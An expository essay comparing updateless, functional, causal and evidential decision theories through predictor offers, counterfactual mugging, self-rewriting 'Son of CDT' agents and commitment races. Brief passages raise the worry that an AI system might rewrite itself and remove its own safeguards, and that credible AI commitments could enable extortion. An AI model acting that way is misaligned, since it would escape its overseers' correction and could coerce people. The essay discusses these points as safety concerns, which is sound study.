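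Dai's theory now goes by the name of updateless decision theory (UDT). It treats the agent as a program S, and the world as a larger program that runs S somewhere inside it. S receives an input, which is everything the agent remembers and perceives, and returns an output. It should return whichever output makes the larger program run in the way the agent likes best. Written as a program, the offer would go roughly like this:

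1. Start with a balance of $0.
2. Work out what S returns for the input "the predictor has given you $10,000 and is asking for $100".
3. If the answer is "pay", add $10,000. Otherwise stop.
4. Run S itself on the same input.
5. If it returns "pay", subtract $100.

Step 2 is the predictor's forecast, and step 4 is your decision tomorrow. The program ends with $9,900 if S returns "pay" and $0 if S returns "refuse". It could end with $10,000 only if S gave two different answers to the same question or the predictor got step 2 wrong.

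An updateless agent doesn't revise its probabilities when it sees something new, but it can still learn. Dai shows this with an urn of five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws the balls one at a time, and before each draw the agent gives a probability that the ball will be red. The policy with the best average score is to answer 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, and so on, as an agent that updated would. The policy already covers every sequence of draws, so the agent only has to look up the answer for the sequence it has seen.

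Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, draws on both. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives this formula for it, in slightly different notation:

Q(s) = [argmax_π Σ_o U(o) × P(Q = π ▷ o)](s)

- Q is the agent's decision procedure, meaning the whole calculation it is now running.
- s is what the agent perceives, such as the $10,000 in its account and the request for $100.
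- π is a policy, which pairs each possible s with an act.
- o is a possible outcome, and U(o) is its utility.
- P(Q = π ▷ o) is the probability that o would come about if the procedure's output were π.
- Σ_o adds up the results for all outcomes, and argmax_π picks the policy with the highest total.

The final (s) means that the agent looks up what this policy prescribes for its actual situation, and does that. As in CDT and EDT, the agent weights utilities by probabilities. But the "if" now covers everything that depends on the procedure's output, including any model of the procedure in a predictor's head, and the agent ranks policies instead of acts. (Yudkowsky and Soares rank single acts in most of their paper, to keep it simple, though they prefer policies. In the offer both methods give the same answer.)

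### The calculation with the money in hand

The day after the agent receives the $10,000, the predictor asks for $100. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) works out what its decision procedure should output in this situation.

- If it returns "pay", the predictor foresaw this with probability p, which makes paying worth 9,900p.
- If it returns "refuse", the agent gains only if the predictor made a mistake, which makes refusing worth 10,000(1 − p).

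Anyone would make this calculation today, before the forecast, and it favours paying as long as the predictor is slightly better than a coin flip. FDT is unusual in that the agent still makes the same calculation tomorrow, when followers of CDT and EDT make different ones.

| Theory | What changes when the agent imagines refusing | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | The act and its effects | $9,900 | $10,000 |
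| EDT | The act and whatever it is evidence for, but not the $10,000, which the agent already knows it has | $9,900 | $10,000 |
| FDT (p = 0.99) | The procedure's output, and with it both the forecast and the act | $9,801 | $100 |

The last row is odd because the agent can see $10,000 in its account and still values refusing at $100. Yudkowsky and Soares work through the same oddity in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Their FDT agent, Fiona, sees a million dollars in the box and calculates that taking both boxes is worth about $11,000, while taking one is worth $990,000. She reasons that if her procedure returned "take both" on seeing a full box, the box would almost certainly be empty. She thinks it makes no sense to imagine her procedure giving one answer while an accurate model of it gives another, and she doesn't think her choice sends a signal into the past.

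Suppose the predictor is never wrong and has paid you. A CDT agent in your position calculates that refusing to pay would leave it with $10,000, even though that would require the predictor to be wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that CDT and FDT agents both have to imagine impossible things, and that FDT agents at least get rich by doing so. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that FDT agents are deluded, but it doesn't show that they imagine the right impossible things.

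### Setting aside what the agent has seen

*Operationalizing FDT*, a post that tries to fill in the theory's details, points out that an agent that thinks of itself as choosing its procedure's output must also "forget" that it has the $10,000. In ordinary causal reasoning, you never know the effects of an act before you choose it, because they come later. But here you know that you have the $10,000 before you act, even though having it depends on what your procedure returns. If you hold on to that knowledge while you imagine a different output, you are back to comparing $9,900 with $10,000, and you refuse to pay.

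Forgetting isn't enough either. The table shows the values each kind of agent compares tomorrow, with the value of paying listed first. For the causal agent that sets the money aside, q is the probability that the predictor has already paid.

| What varies with the agent's answer | It takes the $10,000 as given | It sets the $10,000 aside |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the answer will cause | 9,900 and 10,000 | 9,900q and 10,000q |
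| Whatever the answer is evidence for | 9,900 and 10,000 | 9,900p and 10,000(1 − p) |
| Whatever depends on the procedure's output | 9,900 and 10,000 | 9,900p and 10,000(1 − p) |

The causal agent refuses in both columns, because nothing it does now can change q. The other two refuse if they take the money as given; otherwise, they pay a good predictor. An evidential agent that ignored what it had seen would therefore also pay, and *Operationalizing FDT* leaves open whether that would be the better theory.

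Choosing a whole policy is a simple way for the agent to disregard the fact that it already has the $10,000. The agent compares two policies, paying if asked and refusing if asked, and values each across everything that might happen, including the cases in which the predictor never pays. It looks at its account only to find out which part of the policy applies. Seeing the $10,000 there can't change the ranking, because the ranking didn't depend on whether the money had arrived.

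An agent that does use the fact may prefer not to know it. With a predictor that is right 95 per cent of the time, a follower of EDT could expect $9,400 if its bank balance were hidden, but only $500 if it can see the balance. Before the forecast, it would therefore pay as much as $8,900 to keep the balance hidden. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with a blindfold in the transparent Newcomb's problem, and they find it alarming that a theory of rational choice should lead anyone to pay for ignorance. The blindfold is a precommitment device, which an FDT agent doesn't need because it pays even when it can see the balance.

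Counterfactual mugging shows why it matters how much of its knowledge the agent sets aside. The coin toss doesn't depend on what the agent would do, so an agent that set aside only what depends on its own answer would still know that the coin came up tails, and it would keep its $100. Dai's updateless agent counts both results of the toss, so it values paying at $4,950 more than refusing, and pays. If an obscure mathematical fact replaces the coin, an agent following the version of FDT in *Operationalizing FDT* refuses to pay unless it has made a separate commitment. People who call themselves functional decision theorists may therefore agree about the $10,000 offer but disagree about whether to pay Omega.

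### The argument from needing to precommit

In his 2010 paper on TDT, Yudkowsky argues that a need to precommit can show that a decision theory is flawed. His argument concerns problems he calls time-invariant, in which people who do the same thing at the same time get the same outcome, no matter when they decided to do it. In such a problem, paying to decide early gains you nothing, because you could make the same decision later for free. If you would still pay, it must be because you expect to decide differently later, which Yudkowsky considers a fault in how you decide.

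Someone who signs a binding contract today and hands over $100 tomorrow ends up with $9,900. So does someone who decides on the spot to hand over $100, if the predictor foresees both equally well. But the predictor may be less reliable about people who haven't left a deposit it can see, and then even someone who would pay anyway gains by leaving one. In that case the offer isn't time-invariant, and her deposit doesn't count against her decision theory. Yudkowsky makes a similar allowance for McClennen's game, in which Column may need to do something that Row can check.

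A causal theorist can accept the figures and still reject the conclusion. The agent's preferences never reverse, but a binding decision today causes the predictor to pay. Someone who decides tomorrow ends up with the same amount of money, but her decision causes only the loss of $100. Yudkowsky raises this objection himself and answers that outcomes are the whole purpose of deciding, so two decisions that come with the same outcome shouldn't count as different. But he concedes that he hasn't yet shown that this is the right test. If decisions must also have the same effects to count as the same, the offer isn't time-invariant, and the argument doesn't apply to it.

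He challenges this reply with a case in which evidential theorists need a similar reply. In Newcomb's Soda, the experimenters give you one of two sodas at random to drink. One gives you an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other an unconscious desire for vanilla. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda will receive $1,000,000 after the study. You then choose an ice cream, and you get $1,000 if you eat vanilla. Among earlier participants, 90 per cent of those who chose chocolate ice cream had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90 per cent of those who chose vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda.

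When it is time to choose, a follower of EDT works out what each choice would be worth as news:

- chocolate: 0.9 × 1,000,000 = $900,000
- vanilla: 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $101,000

So it eats chocolate. But before it drinks the soda, a binding decision would be no evidence about which soda is coming. Each soda is equally likely, so vanilla is worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000, and the agent would bind itself to eat vanilla. Eating vanilla pays the same whether the agent decides on it early or late, so by Yudkowsky's test EDT is at fault here, just as CDT is in Newcomb's problem.

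An evidential theorist can object that the early and late decisions provide different evidence. Yudkowsky replies that if we dismiss this excuse, we should also dismiss the causal theorist's excuse that the decisions have different effects. His reply is fair to someone who hasn't taken a side. But a causal theorist thinks that effects matter to a choice and evidence doesn't, so she has a principled reason to accept her own excuse and reject the evidential theorist's.

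An FDT agent eats vanilla because the soda doesn't contain a model of the agent's decision procedure, and it pays the predictor because the predictor's forecast does. In both cases it does what it would have bound itself to do. Yudkowsky asked four friends about Newcomb's problem and the soda. Three took one box, and all four settled on vanilla, though one said chocolate first. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that people don't find the combination strange.

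The soda problem is a weaker case against EDT than it looks. Someone who knows that she follows EDT, and does the sums above, will choose chocolate whichever soda she drank. She therefore can't infer from her choice which soda it was, and the 90 per cent figure holds only for people who choose by taste. Yudkowsky and Soares raise the same difficulty about an older problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and they recommend that philosophers abandon that problem.

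Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a case in which an agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) hears a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows the truth will write to the agent asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is sound and the agent will pay on reading the letter, or the house has termites and the agent won't pay. The predictor explains all this in the letter. If the agent receives the letter, it will pay, even with perfect self-knowledge, because paying would prove that the house is sound. Yet paying has no effect on termites, and the agent would have bound itself beforehand to refuse, because being a payer costs $1,000 whenever the house is sound and makes termites no less likely.

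### Wanting a different decision procedure

A decision procedure is reflectively consistent if an agent using it wouldn't wish to replace it with another. CDT fails this test in the offer because a causal agent that could rewrite its own code this morning would add the rule "pay when the predictor asks", since adding it would cause the $10,000 to arrive. Yudkowsky points out that CDT fails even if the causal theorist is right that the agent's preferences never reverse. A dynamically inconsistent agent is always reflectively inconsistent too, because it wishes that it would later decide differently, but an agent can be reflectively inconsistent for other reasons.

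Some of those reasons don't reflect badly on the agent. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that can read your thoughts and will kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes by alphabetical order. You have to really choose alphabetically, not just take box A because you've worked out that this will save her. Any sensible parent who could rewrite her own mind to choose this way would do so, but that doesn't make alphabetical order a good way to choose. Yudkowsky therefore counts reflective inconsistency as a fault only in problems where the result depends on what you decide, not how you decide it. The offer is one of these, because the predictor pays everyone it expects to hand over the $100, whatever their reasons.

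As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, FDT is reflectively consistent in all such "fair" problems, though they admit that nobody has defined fairness precisely. A game could, for example, punish anyone who does the same thing as a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent. The results would depend only on what the players do, but Fiona would always lose, while a causal agent might not.

Alexander Pruss (2025) thinks the principles favouring one box are the unstable ones. If you discover that you are firmly committed to them, you can be confident that the million is in the box, and then it is irrational to leave the $1,000 behind. Someone who discovers that she is firmly committed to taking both boxes has no such reason to abandon her principles. This is a good objection to an evidential one-boxer, who changes her mind once she knows that the box is full. It is less effective against FDT, because Fiona would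 leave the $1,000 even if she could see the million. Pruss acknowledges that some people endorse doing so, and to show that she is wrong, he would need a separate argument for taking both transparent boxes.

### Whether this is ordinary time inconsistency

In a discussion of one of Yudkowsky's posts, now on the website Read the Sequences, the economist Robin Hanson called Newcomb's problem a simple example of time inconsistency. He argued that you want one thing beforehand and another afterwards, and that a clever agent that foresees this will bind itself. He saw no cause for concern, since the agent would bind itself only to achieve its goals better.

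Yudkowsky answered that in his theory dynamic inconsistency is always a mistake. He said that if a causal agent modifies itself, its self at one time prevails over its selves at other times, but the source of the conflict remains. He argued that an agent's decision shouldn't change from one day to the next if its information and goals stay the same, just as 2 + 2 is 4 in both Dallas and Minneapolis.

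The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because in the offer the agent's information does change. Tomorrow it knows that the predictor has paid. Hanson can say that the question has changed too, and *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency* defends this position. On this view, you should take both boxes if you are choosing now and commit to one if you are choosing in advance, and there is no right answer until someone specifies which. But Schwarz points out that a later self you have bound is like an automaton executing your plan. Even though it was wise to bind that self, this doesn't tell us what it should do if it is free to decide.

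*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* uses Hanson's view to suggest reading FDT as a single, very general precommitment, in which you decide now to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to. Someone who had made this "great commitment" would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker while thinking that paying was obviously irrational. The author doesn't ultimately favour this reading, but thinks it recommends the same acts as FDT without talk of changing the past.

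The reading makes FDT easier to accept, but it brings back the binding that the theory was meant to avoid. Someone who has made the great commitment still wants to keep the $100, so she will pay only if her resolution holds. McClennen, Gauthier and Holton disagree with their critics about whether a resolution can hold and whether it is rational to let it. A follower of FDT in the original sense can reconsider tomorrow as often as she likes, because she will calculate each time that paying is better.

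### What would follow from a different output

The least developed part of FDT is the "if" in its formula. A procedure's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, like the answer to a sum. If yours returns "pay" when the predictor asks, it could not have returned "refuse". To work out the value of refusing, you have to ask what would happen if a mathematical falsehood were true, and nobody has a satisfactory general method for answering such questions. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by assuming that the agent already has a correct diagram of what depends on its procedure. They think working out how to draw the diagram from evidence is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

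In another paper, Soares and Fallenstein discuss two attempts to make such suppositions precise, one using diagrams and one using proofs. An agent of the second kind assumes "my procedure returns 'refuse'" and looks for what it can prove from that. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* describes working code for such agents. Two of them can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if they know each other's code, even though in that game each player does better by betraying the other, and both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The proof method can fail when an agent can prove that it will pay. Supposing that it refuses then leads to a contradiction, from which standard logic lets it prove anything, including that refusing would earn it a million dollars. The *Introduction* acknowledges that the proof method goes wrong in some unusual cases, and that the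 diagrams may not be able to represent much more than one algorithm running in two places.

Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and later published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He objects that the paper doesn't explain its impossible suppositions, and suggests using suppositions that could have been true, such as that you had used a different decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a theory like this. They found that the agent would also have to imagine the predictor forecasting the different procedure instead of the agent's actual one, which they think leads back to the original difficulty.

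*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) nevertheless takes a similar approach. It treats the agent's decision theory as a variable in a causal model and compares the money the agent could expect under each theory. In the offer, suppose the predictor pays with probability a if the agent's theory recommends paying, and with probability b if it recommends refusing. The payer then expects $9,900a and the refuser $10,000b. If the theory completely determines the forecast, the payer expects $9,900 and the refuser nothing. If the theory makes no difference to the forecast, a equals b and the refuser does slightly better. The comparison requires no impossible suppositions, because the agent could have held a different theory. But it shows only which theory is better to have, and a causal theorist already agrees that it is better to be a payer.

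Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop a mathematical theory of agents that don't need these suppositions. Each agent predicts its own actions along with everything else in the world, and treats its choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose, so it cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. It doesn't need to be told that the other agent is similar, because it starts out favouring simpler worlds, and a world with several similar agents is simpler to describe than one whose agents are all different. But the agent reasons evidentially and learns from what it sees, so if it faced the offer, it would presumably take the $10,000 as given and keep its $100.

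*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests software agents that learn by trial and error and prepare for the worst case they consider possible. In its version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor reads the agent's policy, including how often it takes one box. Taking one box is the best policy when the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.55, and the infra-Bayesian agent selects the best policy. However, the agent starts with full knowledge of the rewards and a model in which the prediction depends on its policy. FDT still has no general way of finding this information.

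*Operationalizing FDT* suggests ways to supply the missing definition. One is to count two mathematical facts as connected if a proof of one would help you write a proof of the other. Another is to take a program that assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and rewind it to a time before it had the facts in question. The post's own procedure still relies on intuition at one step.

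The lack of a general account of what depends on a procedure's output matters little in the offer, because the story includes a predictor that foresees what your procedure will return. It matters more in cases that don't specify this dependence. Neal describes a series of problems that starts with a lesion that makes people want to smoke, moves on to one that affects how they make decisions, and ends with Newcomb's problem. He suggests asking at what point a rival theory begins to disagree with CDT. FDT agrees with CDT about the first lesion but not about Newcomb's problem. Without a general account, it is hard to say exactly where between them the disagreement should begin.

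### Selves with different tastes

These theories do not by themselves reconcile present and future selves who want different things. FDT's formula has a single utility function, U, which is enough for the offer because you care only about money on both days. Yudkowsky's comparison with Dallas and Minneapolis also assumes that the agent's goals stay the same.

Under FDT, the agent that plans to wait for $150 on day 11 but prefers $100 at once when day 10 arrives still takes the $100. No predictor has rewarded it for being someone who waits, so choosing its procedure's output instead of its act makes no difference. An agent built to keep its day-0 tastes permanently would wait for the $150. But building it that way would settle the dispute between the earlier and later selves in favour of the earlier one, and nothing in FDT requires that.

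FDT can help when successive selves share a goal. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who values getting fit at $1,000,000 and skipping a session at the gym at $1,000. Fitness takes a few dozen sessions. A causal agent always skips, because going today is neither necessary nor sufficient to make its later selves go. An FDT agent sees that it will face the same decision next week and will use the same procedure to make it. If there are 40 sessions, it is choosing between $1,000,000 and $40,000, so it goes. This is close to Ainslie's account of willpower, except that Ainslie's agent takes today's choice as evidence about the later ones.

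Ahmed's Alice, who accepts one trade on Monday and another on Tuesday, is a harder case. Her two selves are in a prisoner's dilemma, since each gains by accepting its own trade but prefers neither trade to both. If one procedure produced both choices, an FDT agent might refuse both trades and avoid the loss. It isn't clear that one procedure would, since the two selves weigh Wednesday and Thursday differently and so don't do the same calculation. Even if they cooperated, Tuesday's self would still care less about Thursday than Monday's self wants it to.

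## Where a self-bound agent and a policy-choosing agent act differently

In the cases so far, you could bind yourself before the predictor made its forecast. A follower of CDT who does so and a follower of UDT both pay the $100, though the follower of UDT pays without being bound. They act differently when the chance to bind comes after the forecast or never comes.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that an agent that acts as it would ideally have precommitted to act can get the same results as one that did precommit. But an agent that binds itself can use only what it knows on the day it does so, and if it follows CDT, it cares only about what the binding will cause.

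### A forecast made on Monday

Suppose the predictor studies the agent on Monday and makes its final forecast that evening. On Tuesday the agent gets a chance to rewrite its own decision procedure. On Wednesday the agent receives the $10,000 if the predictor predicted that the agent would pay, and on Thursday the predictor asks for the $100.

On Tuesday, a CDT agent can no longer affect Monday's forecast. Let q be the probability it assigns to the forecast having been favourable. If it leaves its procedure alone, it expects to keep any money that arrives, for an expected value of $10,000q. If it adds the rule "pay when asked", the expected value is $9,900q. The rule can only lose it money, so the agent doesn't add it. It would therefore refuse to pay on Thursday, and since the predictor knew this on Monday, the $10,000 doesn't arrive on Wednesday. A UDT agent doesn't need to do anything on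 Tuesday. It pays on Thursday, as the predictor foresaw, and ends the week with $9,900.

The predictor foresees what the agent will do on Tuesday, when the agent can rewrite itself, so if the agent were going to add the rule, it would receive the $10,000. The CDT agent can understand this and still not add the rule, because it treats the existing forecast as fixed, however well the forecast matches its choice.

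If the predictor comes on Tuesday night, after the rewriting, adding the rule causes a favourable forecast. With a perfect predictor the rule is worth $9,900, so the agent adds it. In a similar example from Arbital, a CDT agent that can rewrite itself at 7 a.m. wants its later self to take one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor scans its brain at 8, but both boxes if the predictor scanned it at 6. In both cases the predictor makes its prediction at 9 and expects the agent to follow the same procedure. The agent would also cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a copy made after 7 and betray a copy made before 7, even if the earlier copy had rewritten itself in the same way.

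The days matter only as a convenient way of tracking what the agent can cause. If the predictor makes its forecast on Friday from notes it took on Monday, the agent can't affect the forecast by rewriting itself on Tuesday.

An agent that isn't sure which kind of forecast it faces, and won't be able to tell on Thursday, will usually bind itself. Let d be the probability that the predictor takes a second look after Tuesday and corrects its forecast. Binding is least attractive if the agent is certain that Monday's forecast was favourable. Even then, binding gains $9,900 if there is a second look and costs $100 if there isn't, so it is worthwhile when 9,900d > 100(1 − d), which is true whenever d is above 1 per cent. The CDT agent therefore acts differently from the UDT agent only if it is almost certain that there will be no second look.

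### Son of CDT

The procedure a CDT agent would write for itself is often called "Son of CDT". According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, CDT tells an agent at time t to adopt a procedure that will always do what a causal calculation made at time t would have ranked best. An ordinary CDT agent redoes the calculation at every moment and treats the past as fixed, so on Tuesday it wants to pay the Tuesday-night predictor, but on Thursday it would no longer want to. Son of CDT keeps using Tuesday's calculation.

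Arbital's *Son of CDT* says that the moment when the agent's code was written has "magical significance" for the agent. It acts as though it controls forecasts made by examining its new code, but not those made by examining its old code. Any agents it writes inherit the same special moment.

The CDT agent doesn't need to know on Tuesday which offers are coming. A deposit with a friend covers only the offer the agent had in mind, but a rewritten decision procedure can cover any offer from a predictor that studies the agent later. The table shows who would pay the $100.

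| The offer | CDT agent with a deposit for an offer it expected | Son of CDT, written on Tuesday | UDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected, with a forecast based on a later look | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Unexpected, with a forecast based on a later look | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| Unexpected, with a forecast based on Monday's look | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

The agents also differ in how much they spend to bind themselves and in whether they later want to be released. In another of Arbital's examples, a CDT agent expecting Newcomb's problem pays $100 for an assistant to stand nearby and threaten to shoot it if it takes both boxes. If it unexpectedly got the chance, it would pay another $100 to send the assistant away and then take both boxes. It would do this even if it believed that the predictor had foreseen it and left the opaque box empty, and so would finish with $800.

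Similarly, a CDT agent that had arranged an automatic transfer of $100 to the predictor would pay up to $100 on Thursday to cancel it. A UDT agent wouldn't pay to set up the transfer or to cancel it. Son of CDT may have had to pay for the rewriting, but it doesn't want to be released, because its new procedure ranks paying first. A person who has only made a firm resolution, such as the "great commitment", is more like the agent with the transfer.

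Son of CDT can lose far more than $10,000 by ignoring forecasts based on its old code. In a case from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI system's original code and is deciding whether to release a computer virus. The virus would cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays the researcher $100 million to disable it. The researcher will release it only if confident that the system will pay. Before the researcher decides, the system can patch itself so that it would refuse to pay.

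A CDT system reasons that the researcher is studying its old code, which it can't change. If the researcher concludes that the system will refuse to pay, it is safe with or without the patch. If the researcher concludes that it will pay, the virus is coming, and paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The system therefore expects to gain nothing from the patch and possibly to lose $50 million, so it might pay up to $49 million to avoid being patched. But the researcher can also work out from the old code whether the system would accept the patch, and a system that would accept it never faces the virus.

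*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* argues that people hardly face this problem, because nobody has studied a person's earlier self closely enough to tell whether that person would later make the great commitment or adopt FDT itself. That seems right about people, but it doesn't apply to programs, because anyone who has kept a copy of a program's original code can still study it.

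Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal theorists, including the philosophers Burgess and Joyce, think it is rational to be inconsistent over time in this way, giving up CDT for future dilemmas while keeping it for those already under way. Others look for an agent that wouldn't want to rewrite itself. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies which properties an agent would keep when it modifies itself and sketches basic results for several versions of UDT. The practical concern is that an AI system might start out safe and then remove its own safeguards.

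### Counterfactual mugging without warning

In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a coin. After tails it asks you for $100, and after heads it gives you $10,000 if it predicted that you would pay after tails. *Counterfactual Mugging* notes that if you knew about this in advance, you could sign a contract that would cost you $1,000 if you refused to pay. A CDT agent would sign before the toss if Omega hadn't yet made its prediction, because being bound would then have an expected value of $4,950.

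In the story, however, you hear about the arrangement only after the coin has come up tails. A CDT agent that isn't already bound refuses. A UDT agent pays, even if it didn't exist or know about Omega when the coin was tossed, because it ranks policies as if the coin hadn't yet landed. Son of CDT also pays if its code was written before Omega studied it and tossed the coin.

A commenter on the post defends paying by imagining that Omega had instead told you the coin came up heads, but that you wouldn't get the $10,000 because it had predicted you would refuse to pay after tails. You would then wish you were someone who pays after tails, and to be that person you have to pay when tails comes up. Another commenter objects that the coin has already landed, so the two results are no longer equally likely.

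A third commenter suggests a more ordinary case. While you were out, a lottery van came to your house with the last two tickets for a $10,000 prize. Your friend Bob bought one for you for $100, but it lost, and now he wants his money back. Two other commenters readily agree that you should pay him. But Bob's goodwill matters to you, and nothing in the story suggests that he would have kept the prize if he had expected you not to repay him. If Bob were not a friend, and would have given you the prize only if he expected you to repay him for a losing ticket, it would be much less obvious that you should pay.

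The case for paying is stronger when the game is symmetrical. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid after the other result. Someone who would pay after either result always nets $9,900, and someone who would refuse after either result always gets nothing. A CDT agent that hasn't bound itself refuses whichever way the coin lands, because paying after heads has no effect on what it would have done after tails. Ignoring what you would have done after the other result can therefore leave you worse off for certain, not just on average. But this doesn't show that you should pay in the original game, where someone who pays after tails ends up $100 poorer. Paying in the symmetrical game would pass Gauthier's revised test, which paying in a single round of the original fails.

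### An equally likely opposite predictor

A common objection to paying involves No-mega, a being who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay Omega. According to this objection, if you are equally likely to meet either being, the two possibilities cancel out and you may as well keep your $100.

In fact, they more than cancel out, because paying is the better policy only while the chance of meeting No-mega is below about 0.33. A UDT agent that expected equal odds would refuse. The original $10,000 offer is less vulnerable, because its predictor pays without first tossing a coin. If q is now the probability of meeting an opposite predictor that gives $10,000 to refusers, a policy of paying is worth 9,900(1 − q) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000q. Paying is the better policy until q reaches about 0.497.

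One reply is that there is no reason to stop at No-mega. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invents MetaOmega, who gives $10,000 to the people No-mega wouldn't reward. If you have no evidence for either being, they are equally likely and cancel out. That leaves Omega, for which you have excellent evidence because it is standing in front of you.

But a UDT agent isn't supposed to use that evidence when it ranks policies. If it ranks them as if it had never heard of Omega, then Omega may look no more likely than No-mega. Limiting the policy to paying when Omega asks doesn't help, because No-mega rewards people for being disposed to refuse in exactly that situation. Defenders of paying usually treat Omega's existence as known and the result of the toss as unknown, which gives the familiar expected gain of $4,950. They then need a reason to ignore the result of the toss but not Omega's existence.

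A CDT agent that was warned about Omega doesn't have this difficulty, because when it signs the contract it knows about Omega but not how the coin will land. The objection shows that the right policy depends on what the agent expected beforehand, which isn't given in the story. It doesn't show that a UDT agent should refuse.

### A coin whose result you could have calculated

*Counterfactual Mugging* adds that the coin is deterministic, so it was never going to come up heads. The $4,950 comes only from your not knowing this in advance. Suppose instead that Omega asks you for $100 if the trillionth digit of pi is odd, and gives you $10,000 if it is even and you would have paid had it been odd. Being a payer seems to be worth $4,950 if you have no idea what the digit is, but once you have worked out that it is odd, you can see that an even digit was never possible.

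A CDT agent will bind itself to pay if it gets the chance before it learns the digit and before Omega makes its forecast. Once it knows the digit is odd, it won't bind itself. A UDT agent's choice depends on how much arithmetic it takes for granted when it ranks policies. It refuses if it takes all of mathematics for granted, because paying then loses $100, but it pays if it treats the digit as unknown.

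Treating all of arithmetic as unknown would be absurd. Suppose Omega asks you for $100 because 7 × 8 is even, and says it would have given you $10,000 if the answer had been odd. You didn't know the answer when you were four, but few people would pay for that reason. There is no agreed rule for why the trillionth digit of pi should be treated differently.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* uses the deterministic coin to argue against theories that judge a person's dispositions or rules by their effects. Once you know the coin came up tails, those theories give no weight to heads, because heads was never going to happen. They can recommend paying only if you considered that possibility when you formed the disposition. The post concludes that only a theory that sets aside what you now know will recommend paying in cases you hadn't anticipated. That is true, but it supports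 such a theory only if you already think you should pay.

### Binding yourself too early

The earlier an agent binds itself, the more forecasts it can affect, but the less it knows when it does so. Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* discussed a higher-stakes version in which Omega asks for the murder of 15 people, and at least one said he would comply. Another replied that anyone who seems to face such a request has more likely gone insane than met an honest Omega. Someone who had irrevocably bound himself to obey Omega would have to commit the murders even if he later thought of this.

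You can write exceptions into a commitment, but only those you think of in advance. If other people can predict your exceptions, they can exploit them.

Agents can end up worse off when several of them can bind themselves. Suppose two agents have to divide $10 and would normally take $5 each. Either can first bind itself to accept no less than $8. An agent that sees the other is bound will settle for $2, but if both bind themselves before either sees what the other is doing, they get nothing.

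Let c be the probability that the other agent binds itself:

- binding is worth 8(1 − c)
- waiting is worth 5(1 − c) + 2c

Binding is better while c is below 0.6. If both agents reason like this, then in the stable result each binds itself 60 per cent of the time. Both then get nothing 36 per cent of the time, and each expects $3.20 instead of $5. Binding works only if the other agent isn't already bound, so each has a reason to bind itself first, which is called a commitment race.

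The agents needn't be greedy for this to go wrong. Suppose each binds itself to accept no less than its fair share. One thinks its share is $5, and the other thinks its own is $5.50, perhaps because it did more of the work. Together they demand 50 cents more than the $10 available, so they can't agree on a split and both get nothing.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". An AI system is more trustworthy if it can credibly commit to erasing private information people share with it. But the same ability could make extortion and brinkmanship easier, and leave no way to back out when the stakes are high.

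### Updateless agents in a commitment race

A UDT agent doesn't need to bind itself, but it can still do badly in a commitment race because it chooses its policy without using what it has observed, including that the other agent is already bound. Suppose that, before observing anything, it thought fewer than 60 per cent of the agents it might meet would insist on $8 and the rest would give way. Its best policy would then be to insist on $8 itself, whatever it saw the other agent do. Two such agents get nothing, even if each can see what the other is doing, whereas an unbound CDT agent would have taken the $2.

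Predicting what the other agent will do can be as risky as watching it act. If you work out that your rival will insist on $8, you may give way, and a rival that foresees this has a reason to insist. Each agent may therefore want to fix its policy before it has thought much about the other, which means choosing the policy when it knows least.

Defenders of UDT can reply that an updateless agent still learns. Its policy can specify what to do after every possible discovery, as it does for the balls drawn from Dai's urn. The agent needs to ignore a discovery only when responding to it would let somebody take advantage. But the agent may need to know a lot about other agents to identify those discoveries, and its policy can't cover possibilities the agent has never thought of.

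The agent could also rank policies using most of what it knows today, which would help it avoid foolish ones. But if that knowledge includes the fact that its rival is already bound, it will settle for $2. If it ignores too much of what it knows, it may commit itself to a policy it would have rejected after a little more thought. Nobody has found a general rule for how much to ignore.

Another reply is to make sure that racing doesn't pay. Arbital discusses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. If the second player thinks $5 is fair, it can accept a lower offer of x dollars with probability

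(5/(10 − x))^1.01

A proposer who offers $2 and tries to keep $8 succeeds about 62 per cent of the time, so it expects $4.98, slightly less than it would get by offering $5. Small disagreements about fairness do little damage, because an offer of $4.90 still succeeds about 98 per cent of the time.

This seems much better than refusing every offer below $5. But it discourages only a proposer that foresees the response and cares about it. A proposer that has already bound itself to keep $8 will still demand that much, and 38 per cent of the time both players will get nothing. Arbital also acknowledges that nobody has derived from first principles what the players should count as fair.

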